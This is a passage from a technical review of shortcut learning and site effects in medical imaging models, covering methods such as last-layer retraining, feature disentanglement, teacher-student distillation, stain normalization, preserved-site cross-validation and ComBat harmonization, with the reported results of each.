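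These are the most consistent gains at outside hospitals in this group of methods, but they don't show that the method removed a hospital shortcut. All the real images came from one hospital, so the baseline could not have used the hospital to predict disease. The generated images could weaken the link between disease and a patient's sex or race, because every report appeared with every combination of the two. The link with age remained, because the team changed ages by at most five years. The fairness results only partly fit this explanation. The AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served sex and age groups fell by about a quarter at CheXpert and a fifth at NIH but rose by 7% at PadChest.

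None of the versions was pretrained on real radiographs, so the comparison can't separate the value of generated images from that of pretraining on many more chest X-rays. Moroianu and colleagues also note that their generator was trained on images from a single source and a single view. It could vary the patients in its images, but its training data included no images from another hospital's scanners.

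## Does training a model to ignore a known shortcut help at new sites?

A team can train a network to ignore a particular shortcut instead of using masks, boxes or generated images to give it more information about the disease. This requires either a label that records the shortcut for every image, such as the patient's sex or the image's source, or a smaller dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the disease.

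### Relearning only the last layer

A doctor who looks for fluid in the lungs can use the same sign for pneumonia and for heart failure. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, built a correction on that idea:

1. Start a DenseNet-121 from ImageNet weights and train it on the 14 findings in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.
2. Train the whole network to detect pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, on data where the shortcut doesn't predict pneumonia.
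3. Freeze everything except the last layer, which combines 1,024 features into one output.
4. Train that layer to detect heart failure, on data where the shortcut does predict heart failure.

If $e$ is the frozen part, with the weights $\theta^*$ from step 2, step 4 adjusts only the weights $w$ of the last layer $f$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i L\big(f(e(x_i;\theta^*);\,w),\, y_i\big)$$

The last layer can use a shortcut only if the frozen features already contain it.

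Jabbour and colleagues used 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure from one large hospital. They selected patients so that heart failure was perfectly linked to one attribute. In the age version, every training patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every training patient without it was younger. They did the same for sex, obesity, race and pacemakers. In further experiments, they kept the same patients and smoothed the images slightly differently depending on the diagnosis.

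The table gives the AUC for heart failure on test patients in whom the attribute did not predict the disease. The last column is for the smoothing difference that was easiest for a network to detect.

| Training | Age | Sex | Obesity | Race | Pacemaker | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet start, all layers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Chest X-ray start, all layers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
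| Chest X-ray start, last layer only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The same, with the pneumonia step | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The team tested only on a rearranged split of one hospital's data, with the link removed. It did not test at a new hospital, or with the link kept or reversed. The test set for the five patient attributes had 111 patients, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 0.92 for the best age result).

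Much of the gain came from the better starting network. For pacemakers, starting from chest X-rays raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.81 before the team froze any layers. The training sets were also very small. About 1% of the 679 patients in the race version, or roughly seven people, had heart failure, and a whole network trained from weights learned on photographs would do badly with so few cases even without a shortcut. The clearest evidence for freezing the layers comes from obesity, where it raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74.

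The correction also removed only part of the shortcut. In the sex version, the fully corrected model's outputs still separated women from men with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92 with plain training. With the easily detected smoothing, the fully corrected model reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.82 for a network trained without the link.

Step 2 requires a disease that the shortcut doesn't predict. Jabbour and colleagues varied the correlation between pneumonia and the smoothing from −1 to 1. The correction tolerated weak correlations, but near −1 and 1 it did little better than plain training for the two easier smoothing differences. That would be a problem for a hospital shortcut, because a hospital with sicker patients tends to have more of nearly every disease. A team would first have to balance the pneumonia data across hospitals.

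Some evidence from outside data supports the pretraining half of the method. In Haynes's study of COVID-19 detectors, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on small COVID-19 datasets learned shortcuts and transferred poorly. Networks pretrained on related chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on other datasets and depended less on regions outside the lungs. Such a difference may not show up in an internal score. *Source Matters* found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and on RadImageNet, a medical alternative, classified about equally well but differed in robustness to confounders.

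### Splitting the features in two

Feature disentanglement tries to put the disease and the shortcut in separate places inside the network. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from February 2026, compared several versions. The network turns each image into four numbers. The first two, $z_1$, must predict the disease, and the other two, $z_2$, must predict the shortcut. A penalty $D$ discourages the two parts from carrying the same information:

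$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{disease}}(z_1) + L_{\text{shortcut}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

The versions differ in how they measure $D$. Distance correlation takes every pair of images in a batch and records how far apart they are in $z_1$ and how far apart in $z_2$. It then centres the two tables of distances, $A$ and $B$, and checks whether pairs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other:

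$$D = \frac{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}}, \qquad \text{dCov}(z_1,z_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}$$

The result is zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information has the same property, but estimating it requires training a second network to tell real pairs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ from mismatched ones. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of values in the two parts.

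The benchmark also included an adversarial method, as in DANN, which keeps a single list of features and penalises the model when the shortcut can be predicted from it. The researchers rebalanced the data by repeating images with rare combinations of disease and shortcut until the two were no longer linked, so they discarded no images.

One medical task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. The researchers added a shortcut to the OCT scans by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. In both training sets, the disease matched the shortcut in 95% of images. The table gives the AUC averaged over five training runs.

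| Method | Effusion, link removed | Effusion, link reversed | Drusen, link removed | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
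| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The collections' own test images, which don't have the 95% link, show little of this. On the OCT test images, none of which had the filter, every method, including plain training, scored 0.98 or 0.99. On CheXpert's test images, each method scored the same as on the set with the link removed.

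The benchmark concludes that rebalancing combined with feature separation beats rebalancing alone, and that distance correlation with rebalancing is the most consistent choice. The combination had a clear lead on the eye scans, where the shortcut was artificial. With the link reversed, it scored 0.98 with almost no variation between runs, while rebalancing alone scored 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. On the chest X-rays, where the shortcut was natural, the two scored about the same, at 0.85 and 0.84, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05.

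Distance correlation needed the rebalancing. When disease and shortcut match in 95% of images, their labels have a correlation of 0.9, so the part of the model that predicts disease and the part that predicts the shortcut can't be both accurate and independent. The penalty then works against accuracy, and rebalancing removes this conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information did well without rebalancing. However, mutual information took much longer to train (52 minutes on CheXpert, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing).

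Maximum mean discrepancy did worst of the three measures on the effusion test with the link removed, and its AUC of 0.74 was lower than even plain training's. The benchmark paper suggests it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the penalty, as the benchmark defines it, is close to zero when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are identical copies, so it doesn't force them to differ. On the eye scans with rebalancing, a simple classifier identified the filter as accurately from the disease part as from the shortcut part (96% for both).

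The same check supports Yang and colleagues' point that a network can contain information without using it. A classifier predicted the patient's sex correctly from the disease part of the chest X-ray network 67% of the time after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. The AUCs were nearly the same, but anyone judging the corrections only by how well they hide the shortcut would have seen a large difference.

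The benefits depended on the strength of the link, which the researchers varied up to 98%. On the eye scans, clear improvements began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. All of these tests used rearranged images from the same collections as the training data, so they don't show what happens at a hospital whose images look different.

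### Copying a teacher trained on clean images

Rebalancing and feature separation need a shortcut label for every training image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, replaced those labels with a small set of clean images, on which they trained a "teacher" network. A "student" network then learned from the larger, contaminated set while imitating the teacher:

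1. Train the teacher on 20% of the images, without the shortcut, and freeze it.
2. Attach a small classifier, or probe, to each intermediate layer of the teacher and train the probes to predict the disease.
3. Attach probes to the student in the same way.
4. Train the student on the other 80% of the images. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for every layer at which its probe's prediction differs from the teacher's.
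5. After each pass through the data, freeze the student briefly and update its probes.

With $p_i$ for the student's prediction at layer $i$ and $q_i$ for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree. The layers matter because, in Boland and colleagues' tests, planted noise made a plainly trained network overconfident in its earliest layers, while a small planted square did so mainly in later ones. When the student copied only the teacher's final output, its AUC on the CheXpert shortcut tests was 0.61 to 0.68. Copying five intermediate layers as well raised it to between 0.69 and 0.76, about as high as copying all 17.

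The CheXpert task was to detect pneumothorax, with 2,914 training images. Boland and colleagues added one of three shortcuts to the diseased images: faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a square whose position varied. The table gives AUCs for models trained on data where the shortcut was perfectly linked to pneumothorax. The shortcut was equally common in both classes in the first test and absent from the second and third, the last of which used 1,000 MIMIC-CXR images.

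| Planted shortcut | Training | Shortcut present, no link | Shortcut absent | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Plain | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Noise | With teacher | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| Fixed square | Plain | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Fixed square | With teacher | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| Moving square | Plain | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Moving square | With teacher | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
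| None | Plain | 0.709 to 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.737 |

Boland and colleagues compared the share of pneumothorax cases each network caught with and without the planted cue, but did not report an AUC with the link reversed. When the cue was a fixed square, the plain network caught every case with the square and none without it, while the student's detection rate differed by 8 percentage points. When the cue was noise, the student's rate differed by 38 points, compared with 13 for a network trained on clean images, so the student still relied partly on the noise.

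MIMIC-CXR comes from a real second hospital, and the student matched or beat the network trained on clean images there. But the shortcut was artificial and did not exist at that hospital, so the test shows that the student learned to detect pneumothorax despite the planted cue, not that it ignored image features that identify a real hospital. CutMix, a simpler method that replaces patches of one training image with patches from another, also handled the moving square, scoring 0.724 at MIMIC-CXR, but it scored only 0.526 with noise. Noise probably resembles a scanner difference more closely than a square does, so the teacher's advantage on noise is the more relevant result.

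Several tests suggest that the method could be practical. It kept working when the team planted two shortcuts at once, and a small AlexNet could teach a larger network. On skin lesion images, a teacher trained on only 56 clean examples substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, though larger clean sets worked better. Most of these tests used validation images in which the shortcut was balanced, which would have helped any method stop training at the right time. On artificial brain scans, where the shortcut was linked to the label in the validation images just as in the training images, the method reduced the difference in missed cases but didn't eliminate it.

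The hard part for a hospital would be finding clean images, meaning ones without the shortcut. Boland and colleagues had them because they had added the shortcut themselves. The images used to train their teacher model presumably still included chest drains, which Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues showed to matter in CheXpert. A teacher that relies on drains would pass that reliance on to the student. Because MIMIC-CXR patients have drains too, the student could still score well on that outside dataset.

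### COVID-19 detectors at hospitals they had not seen

COVID-19 detectors provide a harder test, with a natural shortcut and a real change of hospital. Ben Ahmed's 2022 University of South Florida dissertation, *Towards High Performing and Reliable Deep*, presents shortcut learning as a critical problem for these detectors and proposes ways to mitigate it. Ben Ahmed, Hall and colleagues published a shortcut correction the same year in IEEE Access. According to Boland and colleagues, the team normalised the images, cropped them to the region of interest and rotated some of them, among other steps. On both internal and external data, models trained this way were much less affected by biases in the training data than models trained without these steps.

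A team can apply this pipeline without labelling any shortcut, but has to know roughly where the shortcuts are. Boland and colleagues point out that choices such as the crop depend on the disease and need adjusting for each task. Cropping alone had not been enough in a 2021 study, where Ben Ahmed and colleagues concluded that networks given cropped lungs still learned features of the data source.

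Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, compared preprocessing with training against an adversary. They trained models to distinguish healthy lungs, ordinary pneumonia and COVID-19 on COVIDx, which combines five collections. They tested the models on 31,530 radiographs from CC-CCII, a Chinese consortium of hospitals that supplied no training data. The preprocessing masked everything outside the lungs and evened out the contrast.

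They froze three existing networks and trained a few small layers on top. They trained the adversary to predict the source collection from the output of those layers. At the end of each pass through the data, they trained the adversary until it stopped improving, which made the results vary less between runs. The penalty began at ten times the weight of the disease loss and was scheduled to fall to equal weight by the 200th pass. Each cell below gives the AUC on COVIDx and then on CC-CCII.

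| Starting network | Plain | Preprocessing | Adversary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest X-rays | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.92, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.68 | 0.87, 0.71 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.94, 0.67 | 0.85, 0.73 | 0.85, 0.73 |
| Trained on COVIDx (COVID-Net) | 0.96, 0.59 | 0.89, 0.63 | 0.92, 0.67 | 0.83, 0.62 |

The adversary raised the outside AUC by 0.08 to 0.13 and beat preprocessing for all three networks. As intended, it also made the source collection harder to identify from the learned features. A simple classifier's AUC for this task was 0.93 to 0.97 before the correction and 0.53 to 0.57 after it. Preprocessing left that AUC at 0.80 or higher. Adding the adversary to preprocessing helped two of the networks but lowered COVID-Net's outside AUC from 0.63 to 0.62.

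These are real improvements at new hospitals, which none of the rearranged splits can show, but the corrected models still performed poorly. The highest accuracy on outside data, averaged over the three classes, was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Trivedi and colleagues chose not to retrain the frozen networks, partly because picking the version that did best on CC-CCII would have turned that dataset into tuning data. That choice makes their outside scores more credible, although all of them come from a single collection.

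The gains may also have little to do with COVID-19. Each AUC is the average of three, one per class. In the training data, all of the healthy images and 6,012 of the 6,040 pneumonia images came from one collection, which had no COVID-19 images. The source could therefore hardly help to separate healthy lungs from pneumonia, but it identified COVID-19 almost perfectly. An adversary that hid the source completely would also have to hide most of what distinguishes the COVID-19 images, including real signs of the disease. Trivedi and colleagues noticed that COVID-19 and pneumonia became harder to tell apart in the corrected features. The higher average AUC on outside data could come partly from better separation of healthy lungs from diseased ones, and only a separate AUC for COVID-19 would show how much.

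## Do stain normalization and scanner harmonization remove the site's signature?

Adversarial training is meant to hide an image's source inside the network. A team can also try to remove signs of the source before training, by adjusting images or measurements so that those from different sites look alike. Pathology researchers do this with stain normalization, which recolours images of tissue slides. Brain imaging researchers often harmonize their measurements with a statistical model called ComBat.

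### How a laboratory leaves traces on a slide

A pathology laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and dyes it. Most laboratories use both hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide, and software cuts the very large image into small patches for a neural network.

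Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each step varies between laboratories. Some laboratories freeze the tissue and others fix it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. The dye recipe and staining time affect the colours. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and the saved files may differ in compression. The patients also differ between laboratories.

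The team measured these traces in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. Colour statistics, such as the average and spread of the red, green and blue values, varied between hospitals. Texture statistics, which record how often pixels of particular brightness levels lie next to each other, also varied.

### Macenko normalization step by step

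A dye absorbs a fixed share of the light that passes through each layer of it, so brightness falls by multiplication. *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the relationship, the Beer-Lambert law, for each colour channel $c$:

$$I_c = I_0\, e^{-S_c \cdot C}$$

$I_0$ is the brightness of bare glass, $C$ contains the amounts of the two dyes in the pixel, and $S_c$ contains the strength with which each dye absorbs that colour. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If one layer of dye lets through half of the red light, its optical density is $-\log_{10}(0.5) = 0.30$. Two layers let through a quarter, for an optical density of 0.60. A pixel's optical density is therefore a weighted sum of a hematoxylin colour and an eosin colour.

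Macenko and colleagues' method, a common choice, estimates the two dye colours from the slide itself. Anghel, Stanisavljevic and colleagues (2019), in *A High-Performance System for Robust Stain Normalization of Whole-Slide Images in Histopathology*, list its steps, which amount to the following:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values of every pixel to optical densities.
2. Drop the pixels with almost no dye, which show bare glass.
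3. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in three dimensions and find the plane that best fits the points. If only two dyes made the colours, all the points lie close to one plane.
4. Project the points onto the plane and measure the angle of each. Pixels that are mostly hematoxylin lie towards one edge and pixels that are mostly eosin towards the other.
5. Take the angles near the two extremes, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, as the colours of the two dyes.
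6. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains, and find the near-maximum amount of each on the slide.
7. Rescale the amounts so that the near-maximum values match those of a reference slide, and recolour the pixels with the reference slide's dye colours.

Suppose a pixel contains 1.2 units of hematoxylin on a slide whose near-maximum is 2.0. If the reference slide's near-maximum is 1.5, normalization changes the pixel's value to 0.9 units. That is 60% of the near-maximum both before and after, so the nuclei still stand out from their surroundings.

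Reinhard normalization is an older method that doesn't model the dyes. According to *Staining normalization in histopathology* (2026), it converts the image to a colour space with nearly independent channels, then matches each channel's mean and standard deviation to those of a reference image. This can erase real differences, such as the difference in average colour between a patch crowded with dark tumour nuclei and a patch of fat.

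Macenko normalization can also go wrong. Anghel and colleagues found that the best cut-off for bare glass (step 2) varied widely between images in one dataset, and that dirt and stain spots could distort the estimated dye colours. They trained a network to find tumours in prostate biopsies, and its F1 score on unseen test images was 0.79 when trained with normalization and 0.74 without. A version of the normalization that detects poor-quality slides and treats them differently raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.87. All 96 biopsies in that dataset came from one make of scanner, so this wasn't a test at a new laboratory.

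### Varying the colours during training

Stain augmentation randomly alters the colours of each training patch, rather than making all slides look alike, so that a particular shade no longer reliably indicates a hospital. In a light version, Howard and colleagues multiplied the hue, saturation and brightness of each patch by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. In a heavy version, they multiplied the hue and saturation by factors between 0.7 and 1.3.

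A hospital that uses a model trained on normalized slides has to normalize every new slide, and a poor estimate of the dye colours can spoil the result. Augmentation needs no reference slide and does not alter new slides, but it prepares the network only for the range of colours the team chose. Neither method is designed to change texture.

### Identifying the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

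Howard and colleagues tested whether these methods hide which hospital a slide came from. They took slides of six cancers from more than 3,000 TCGA patients and trained a network for each cancer to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. The average AUC for separating one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network given only clinical information, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, had an average AUC of 0.623, so the patients' recorded characteristics explain little of the signature.

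The team repeated the test with Macenko normalization, Reinhard normalization, two kinds of greyscale conversion, and augmentation. Normalization lowered the AUC modestly, but it stayed above 0.850 for every cancer and normalization method. The greyscale methods lowered it most. Normalization made some colour statistics more alike across hospitals, but for breast cancer the texture statistics still differed more than any colour statistic did.

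They also simulated a signature with slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. The network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. The team could tint the targets slightly, raising their hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%, or make them biologically different by choosing tumours without the estrogen receptor. When every target had the tint, the AUC was 1.00. Greyscale normalization lowered it the most, to 0.934. Once many targets had the tint, the biological difference no longer steadily improved performance. Howard and colleagues conclude that slide processing, not differences between patients, accounts for most of the site signature.

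### How mixed folds inflate the scores

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut in TCGA because patients differ so much between hospitals. In breast cancer, for example, ancestry, receptor status and progression-free survival all varied significantly between hospitals. Many studies trained and tested on TCGA alone, with slides from the same hospitals in both sets.

Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. Leinonen and colleagues' test with whole ECG sources used the same idea. The difficulty is that a random allocation of hospitals could leave one fold with most of the diseased patients. The team therefore let an optimization program choose the allocation. Let $m_{s,c}$ be 1 if site $s$ goes into fold $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $n_{s,f}$ be the number of patients at site $s$ in class $f$ (for example,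 with or without a mutation). With $k$ folds, the program minimises

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} m_{s,c}\, n_{s,f} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s} n_{s,f}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c m_{s,c} = 1 \text{ for every } s$$

In an invented example, four hospitals have 100 patients each, of whom 40, 10, 25 and 25 have the mutation. If the hospitals are divided into two folds, each fold should contain 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without. Pairing the first two hospitals meets this target exactly, so the error is zero. Pairing the first with the third puts 65 patients with the mutation in one fold and 35 in the other, which gives an error of 900.

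The program found a perfect allocation for 32 of the 58 features studied. Seven features had a meaningful imbalance, all in colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had contributed patients.

For each feature, the team trained networks with ordinary folds and with preserved-site folds. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved-site folds, and the change ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a drop of 0.291. Of the 56 features the networks could predict with ordinary folds, they could no longer predict 20 with preserved-site folds. The table shows some of the affected features.

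| Feature | Cancer | AUC, sites mixed across folds | AUC, each site in one fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
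| Mucinous (mucus-producing) tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly kept their scores, as did some that they can't easily see, including TP53 mutations in several cancers. The scores below 0.5 probably reflect chance, because some of these mutations were rare.

Normalization helped here, although it did not hide which hospital an image came from. Without it, 35.7% of the predictable features became undetectable with preserved-site folds. With normalization or augmentation, the share ranged from 17.5% (Macenko) to 26.8% (Reinhard). Each method has its own list of predictable features, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the networks relied more on the tissue when the colour differences were smaller. Howard and colleagues recommend these methods for that reason.

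The University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry, provides a more direct example of the harm. Networks wrongly predicted African ancestry for its patients of European ancestry more often with ordinary folds than with preserved-site folds. Only three of the 20 patients were of European ancestry, though, and the team treated 2,206 patches as independent in its significance test.

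Preserved-site cross-validation measures how much site cues inflate performance, but it doesn't stop a network from learning them from the training hospitals. Part of the performance drop may also come from unfamiliar staining at the held-out hospitals rather than from losing the shortcut. The test can hide a real link between tissue and outcome if the link exists at only one hospital. And because every fold comes from TCGA, it can't detect a signature common to the whole archive, so it does not replace an external test.

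### Do large pathology models still encode the hospital?

Pathology foundation models learn from very large, varied collections of unlabelled slides. A team then trains a small classifier on the features these models produce. The foundation models' developers hoped this variety would make the source hospital matter less, but tests since 2025 have found strong hospital signatures in nearly all of them.

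de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches of five cancers from five TCGA sites. A simple classifier identified the site from the features of one model, Phikon-v2, with 99.3% accuracy, and the cancer type with 83.0%. The researchers also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar features. They divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same site and called the ratio the robustness index. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, had an index above 1.

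Errors followed the same pattern. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest of the neighbours responsible came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the hospital didn't matter. The study didn't include new hospitals, and de Jong and colleagues doubt that the cancer-type scores would carry over to them.

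Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models with a score for each patch. Let $d_{\text{bio}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $d_{\text{site}}$ the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The margin is

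$$\frac{d_{\text{site}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{site}} + d_{\text{bio}}}$$

If $d_{\text{bio}}$ is 0.2 and $d_{\text{site}}$ is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital matters more than the diagnosis. Patches from the same slide don't count as neighbours. The table gives results for some of the models on 20,400 lymph-node patches. The two accuracy columns show how well a nearest-neighbour classifier identified tumour and hospital.

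| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
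| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

All 20 pathology models revealed the hospital, with accuracies from 91% to 100%, and all 20 had some patches with negative margins. Training on slides did not guarantee a better margin. DINOv2-B, which was trained only on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was the worst at detecting tumour.

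Grisi and colleagues also tested whether classifiers rely on the hospital by training simple classifiers on the models' features and gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher margins lost less performance. The rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 on the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on unseen ones. The weaker correlation at unseen hospitals makes sense because performance there also depends on unfamiliar staining and scanners.

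Even without a deliberate link, performance falls at other institutions. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. Foundation models did better than an ordinary network, but the best still lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Scanner differences were the main cause of the loss, and adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) also found twelve pathology models more robust than ordinary networks. Medium-sized models did as well as larger ones, so building bigger models is unlikely to solve the problem.

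### Training on the same slide from several scanners

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, measured how much the laboratory and scanner change a patient's result. They had two slides from each of 2,875 patients in a colorectal cancer trial. A UK laboratory had stained and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines.

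The team trained survival classifiers on the features of eight foundation models. The classifiers gave two versions of a patient's slides the same classification 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. A simple classifier trained to recognise the five scanners on another trial's slides identified the scanner correctly at least 98.6% of the time.

Their correction leaves the foundation model unchanged and adds two penalties when training the classifier:

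$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{features}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{score}}$$

The term $L_{\text{features}}$ makes the features of the same spot of tissue more similar across scanners and the features of different patients less similar. The term $L_{\text{score}}$ is the squared difference between the predictions for two scans of the same slide. With both penalties, agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight models, and the ranking of patients by survival improved significantly for seven. In a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUC with Virchow2 features rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

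This is better evidence than a drop in site detectability, because the correction improved diagnosis on patients from outside the training data. The scanners were probably familiar, though, since the team also had slides from other trials scanned on the same machines. The method needs the same slides from several scanners, which few hospitals have. The best penalty strength also ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so a team would need tuning data to set it.

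Other teams have corrected the foundation models themselves. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the robustness index rose for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. It uses a later version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1.

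The index measures how the features group together, not how many patients a classifier diagnoses correctly at a new hospital. It also counts only patches with an informative neighbour nearby, which can leave out many of them. Grisi and colleagues calculated that 10% to 46% of the lymph-node patches contributed to it, depending on the model. The largest gains from fine-tuning were also on lymph-node slides.

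### The ComBat model for scanners

ComBat began as a correction for laboratory batches in genetics, and researchers later adapted it to MRI. It usually works on measurements taken from a scan, such as the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) in each region. *Comparison of single and multitask learning for predicting cognitive decline* (2021), which used it to reduce differences between 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners, gives the model for person $j$ at site $i$:

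$$x_{ij} = \alpha + C_{ij}\beta + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $C_{ij}\beta$ is the effect of known characteristics such as age, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the person's own deviation. The site adds a shift $\gamma_i$ and multiplies the deviation by a scale $\delta_i$. To harmonize a value, ComBat removes both:

$$x_{ij}^{\text{ComBat}} = \frac{x_{ij} - \hat\alpha - C_{ij}\hat\beta - \gamma_i^*}{\delta_i^*} + \hat\alpha + C_{ij}\hat\beta$$

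The stars mark estimates that ComBat has shrunk towards a common value. A site with few scans gives an unreliable shift for any one brain region, so ComBat pulls it towards the site's average shift over all regions, $\bar\gamma_i$. If $\hat\gamma_i$ is the raw shift, $n$ the number of scans, $s^2$ the variance between people at the site and $\tau^2$ the variance of the site's shifts between regions, then

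$$\gamma_i^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma_i + s^2\,\bar\gamma_i}{n\tau^2 + s^2}$$

ComBat treats the scale in a similar way. This invented example, in millimetres, leaves out age and ComBat's initial standardization of the data. A site has 10 scans. Its raw shift for one region is 0.30, its average shift is 0.10, $s^2$ is 0.04 and $\tau^2$ is 0.004. The two weights are equal, so the shrunken shift is 0.20. With 90 scans it would be 0.28, because more data justifies less shrinkage. If the overall average is 2.50 and the scale is 1.25, a measured thickness of 2.95 becomes (2.95 − 2.50 − 0.20)/1.25 + 2.50 = 2.70.

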